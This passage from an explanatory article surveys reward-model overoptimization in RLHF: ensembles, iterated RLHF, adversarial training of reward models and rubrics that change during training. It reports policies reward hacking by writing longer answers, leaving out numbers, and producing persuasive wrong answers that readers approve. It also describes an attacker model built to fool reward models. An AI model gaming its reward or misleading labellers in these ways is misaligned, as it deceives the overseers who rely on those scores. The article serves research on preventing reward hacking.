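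This looks like an effect of the capability gap, but the experiment can't separate that from the effect of the reward models' accuracy. The three reward model sizes averaged 65.8%, 69.3% and 71.4% accuracy on held-out comparisons, and all trained the same policy. A less accurate reward model might have failed just as badly with a smaller policy.

The gold scores may also be too favourable, because the gold model was trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models and could share some of their errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a separate language model to compare the answers, they found more reward hacking than they had with the gold model.

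### Errors that every member shares

Different pretraining did not remove several obvious exploits:

- On requests for help, the share of answers written as lists rose to about half. In the human comparisons, it was about 8% for both preferred and rejected answers.
- Summaries trained for general quality doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

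In the human comparisons, the preferred summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. The reward models all learned to favour length, and training led the policy to write summaries far longer than those people had compared. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensemble members tend to disagree about borderline cases similar to their training data. Far from that data, they may all extend the same pattern and give similar scores that are much too high.

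Mistaken labels create a similar problem even when the answers are familiar. In the earlier example, labellers believed an invented statistic, so the reward model trained on their labels scored the answer containing it above a correct one. Five reward models that fitted those labels would all score the wrong answer higher by the same margin, so taking their lowest score would work no better than taking their average, and there would be no variance to penalize.

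The noise that Coste and colleagues added is a fair imitation of careless labellers. It doesn't test what happens when labellers all fall for the same trick, because random errors usually don't change which answer scores higher.

An ensemble could do better if its members learned from groups of people with different blind spots. An answer would then be rejected based on its worst-case score if any group had learned to recognize its flaw. Neither ensemble study tried this, since all the members within each study learned from the same labels.

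Reducing the computation an ensemble needs may make shared errors more likely. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes methods that do this by giving several scoring layers a common network or averaging the weights of several reward models. However, sharing one pretrained network removes differences in pretraining, the source of variety that worked best for Eisenstein and colleagues.

### Retraining on the policy's new answers

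Retraining targets the unfamiliar answers directly. After some optimization, the developer samples new answers from the policy, collects comparisons between them, trains a new reward model and optimizes again. This is called iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the policy has learned to write needlessly long answers, comparisons in which people reject them can train the new reward model to score them lower.

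Gao and colleagues used their law for reinforcement learning to predict the benefit. Suppose that k rounds together move the policy a distance d, with each round covering d/k. Adding the gold reward from each round gives

R = k·(d/k)·(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The gain over a single round of the same total distance is therefore β·d·log k. In the earlier example with α = 1 and β = 0.25, one round that stops at its peak has d = 20.1 and a gold reward of 5.02. Splitting the same distance into two, three or four rounds raises the predicted reward to 8.50, 10.54 or 11.98 respectively, with each extra round adding less than the one before.

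The prediction assumes that α and β are the same in every round and that distances, measured as the square root of the KL divergence, add across rounds. It also can't hold for very short rounds, because the original law fails close to the starting policy.

The coefficients can't stay constant forever either. If they did, a developer who ran every round to its peak would gain as much from the tenth round as from the first. Answers can't keep improving at that rate, because the policy eventually has less left to learn.

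### What happened over four rounds

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters, so the policy was about 6 or 2.5 times the size of its reward model, respectively. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled 1,000 new comparisons in each round. Most configurations used eight random seeds.

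In the best approach, the researchers trained each new reward model on all comparisons collected so far and reset the policy to its starting point before optimizing again. The gap between the proxy and gold scores shrank with each round, although the improvement slowed after the third and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, but after four rounds it stayed positive however the researchers combined the comparisons.

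Only part of this improvement came from having more labels. A reward model trained on just the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first one, which was trained on 1,000 comparisons of the starting policy's answers, so new answers helped even when the number of labels stayed the same. However, the first reward model had very little data, so a developer who starts with a well-trained one may gain less.

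These results don't confirm the log k formula. Wolf and colleagues did not fit it, and their best method doesn't match the formula's assumptions, because it returns the policy to its starting point and so the distances don't accumulate. Slowing gains are consistent with log k, but also with many other formulas.

The version closest to the formula continued each round from the latest policy, and it did worst. The policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. The formula can explain some of this, since a round that goes far enough past its peak loses gold reward. But Wolf and colleagues also found that the policy's answers became less varied. This is evidence against constant coefficients, because it left later rounds with less to learn from.

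Starting each round from a point between the previous round's starting and final policies worked better. The average gold score improved steadily, but runs that had overoptimized badly still did not recover. A developer who continues from an earlier policy should therefore stop each round before the policy overoptimizes much, which is hard to do without gold labels.

With 70-million-parameter reward models, combining the models from successive rounds by averaging their scores or weights was no better than using the latest one. With 160 million parameters, the average and worst-case ensembles came close to the method that kept all the comparisons. Larger reward models, which help by themselves, may therefore also make ensembles more useful.

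### When the labeller can't see the new errors

In this experiment, the labeller was 17 times the size of the policy, and its scores were correct by definition. Iterated RLHF worked with a policy larger than its reward model, but the experiment didn't include a policy that could fool the labeller. Gao and colleagues' formula also excludes that case, because it assumes that the new labels reflect the gold reward.

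Suppose that a labeller compares correct answers with answers that contain a new kind of error. The labeller notices the error in a share s of the comparisons and otherwise guesses. The correct answer then wins (1 + s)/2 of the time, and a Bradley–Terry reward model that fits these labels scores it higher by

log((1 + s)/(1 − s)).

If the labeller notices 90% of the errors, the correct answer leads by 2.94, which strongly discourages the error. If the labeller notices 10%, the lead is only 0.20. If the error also makes the answer more persuasive, the correct answer may lose most of the comparisons, in which case retraining will reward the error.

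In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, readers approved more of a policy's wrong answers after it was trained with reinforcement learning. If such readers labelled the policy's new answers to retrain the reward model, their comparisons could teach it to favour the policy's most convincing mistakes. The reward model would then agree more closely with its labellers, so a developer who measured the gap against their judgment would think it was closing.

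To prevent this, the labellers need more time, better tools or help from another model, as in the debate experiments, so that they can recognize the errors.

### Training on deliberate attacks

A developer can also search for a reward model's mistakes before a policy finds them. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter attacker policy to find answers that the target reward model scored above average but a second reward model scored very low.

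In a test with simulated labels, the target also had 8 billion parameters, and a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores. With four attempts per prompt, the attacker fooled the target on all 128 test prompts, using answers that the gold model ranked among the worst. A policy trained for three times the best number of steps produced such answers on only 1.3% of prompts. Ordinary training may therefore leave many serious mistakes undiscovered, and a policy that searches better could find more of them.

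The same attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against well-known reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Some of the attack's answers had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle. The largest target had over 40 times as many parameters as the attacker, so size alone gave little protection.

Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 comparisons to the training data that marked the attacker's answer as worse than an ordinary one, trained a new reward model, and attacked it again. After two rounds the attack no longer worked, and reinforcement learning could continue for about three times as many steps without visible reward hacking.

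This method needs no new human labels, but it assumes that strong disagreement between reward models signals a bad answer. The correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.70 for the attacker's answers and only −0.05 for ordinary ones. If both reward models overrate the same mistake, the attacker isn't rewarded for finding it. The two models might also disagree about a strong policy's good but unfamiliar answer, and the method would then train the reward model to reject it.

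These results show that a smaller model can expose a larger one's mistakes. Because the attacker was never larger than the reward model, they don't show that adversarial training protects a reward model from a more capable policy.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports similar benefits for policies of 3 and 8 billion parameters. Policies trained against reward models hardened this way stayed closer to their starting points, and a language-model judge preferred their answers. Other methods continuously train the policy and the reward model against each other, but *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) warns that this can be unstable because the policy's target keeps changing.

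### Rubrics that change during training

When a judge scores answers with a rubric, a developer can change the criteria without retraining the judge. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models to write research reports, updates its rubrics as the policy finds new evidence and develops new behaviors. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), these updates include adding negative rules when a new form of reward hacking appears.

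*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also changes how the judge turns criteria into a score. For example, if the judge gives one overall mark, an answer with invented statistics can still score well even after a criterion requiring evidence is added. Deducting points specifically for unsupported claims works better.

Every five training steps, a language model examines the policy's recent answers and proposes changes to the scoring system. The program then scores the same answers with the old and new versions, and adopts a change only if it corrects the problem cases without disturbing the scores of sound answers.

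This method improved benchmark scores over the starting policy by 2.107 points in writing and 4.767 points in roleplay. According to three different judges, it did better than the fixed and changing rubrics Li and colleagues compared it with. A 27-billion-parameter model graded the training answers for every rubric method. The comparison varied the scoring system, so it doesn't show whether the method would still work as the policy became more capable than the grader.

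Two simpler approaches leave out this continuous diagnosis. *Rubric Dropout* randomly removes some criteria at each step, which makes it harder for the policy to tailor its answers to one fixed list but can't supply a missing criterion. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs flaws in the rubric before training begins. These repairs can't cover a mistake that nobody anticipated, and the paper suggests combining them with methods that act during training.

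Updating a rubric has the same basic limit as collecting new labels. A model that reviews the policy's answers can write a rule against invented statistics only if it can detect that the statistics are invented. If it can't, it may treat the answer as well supported and leave the rubric unchanged.
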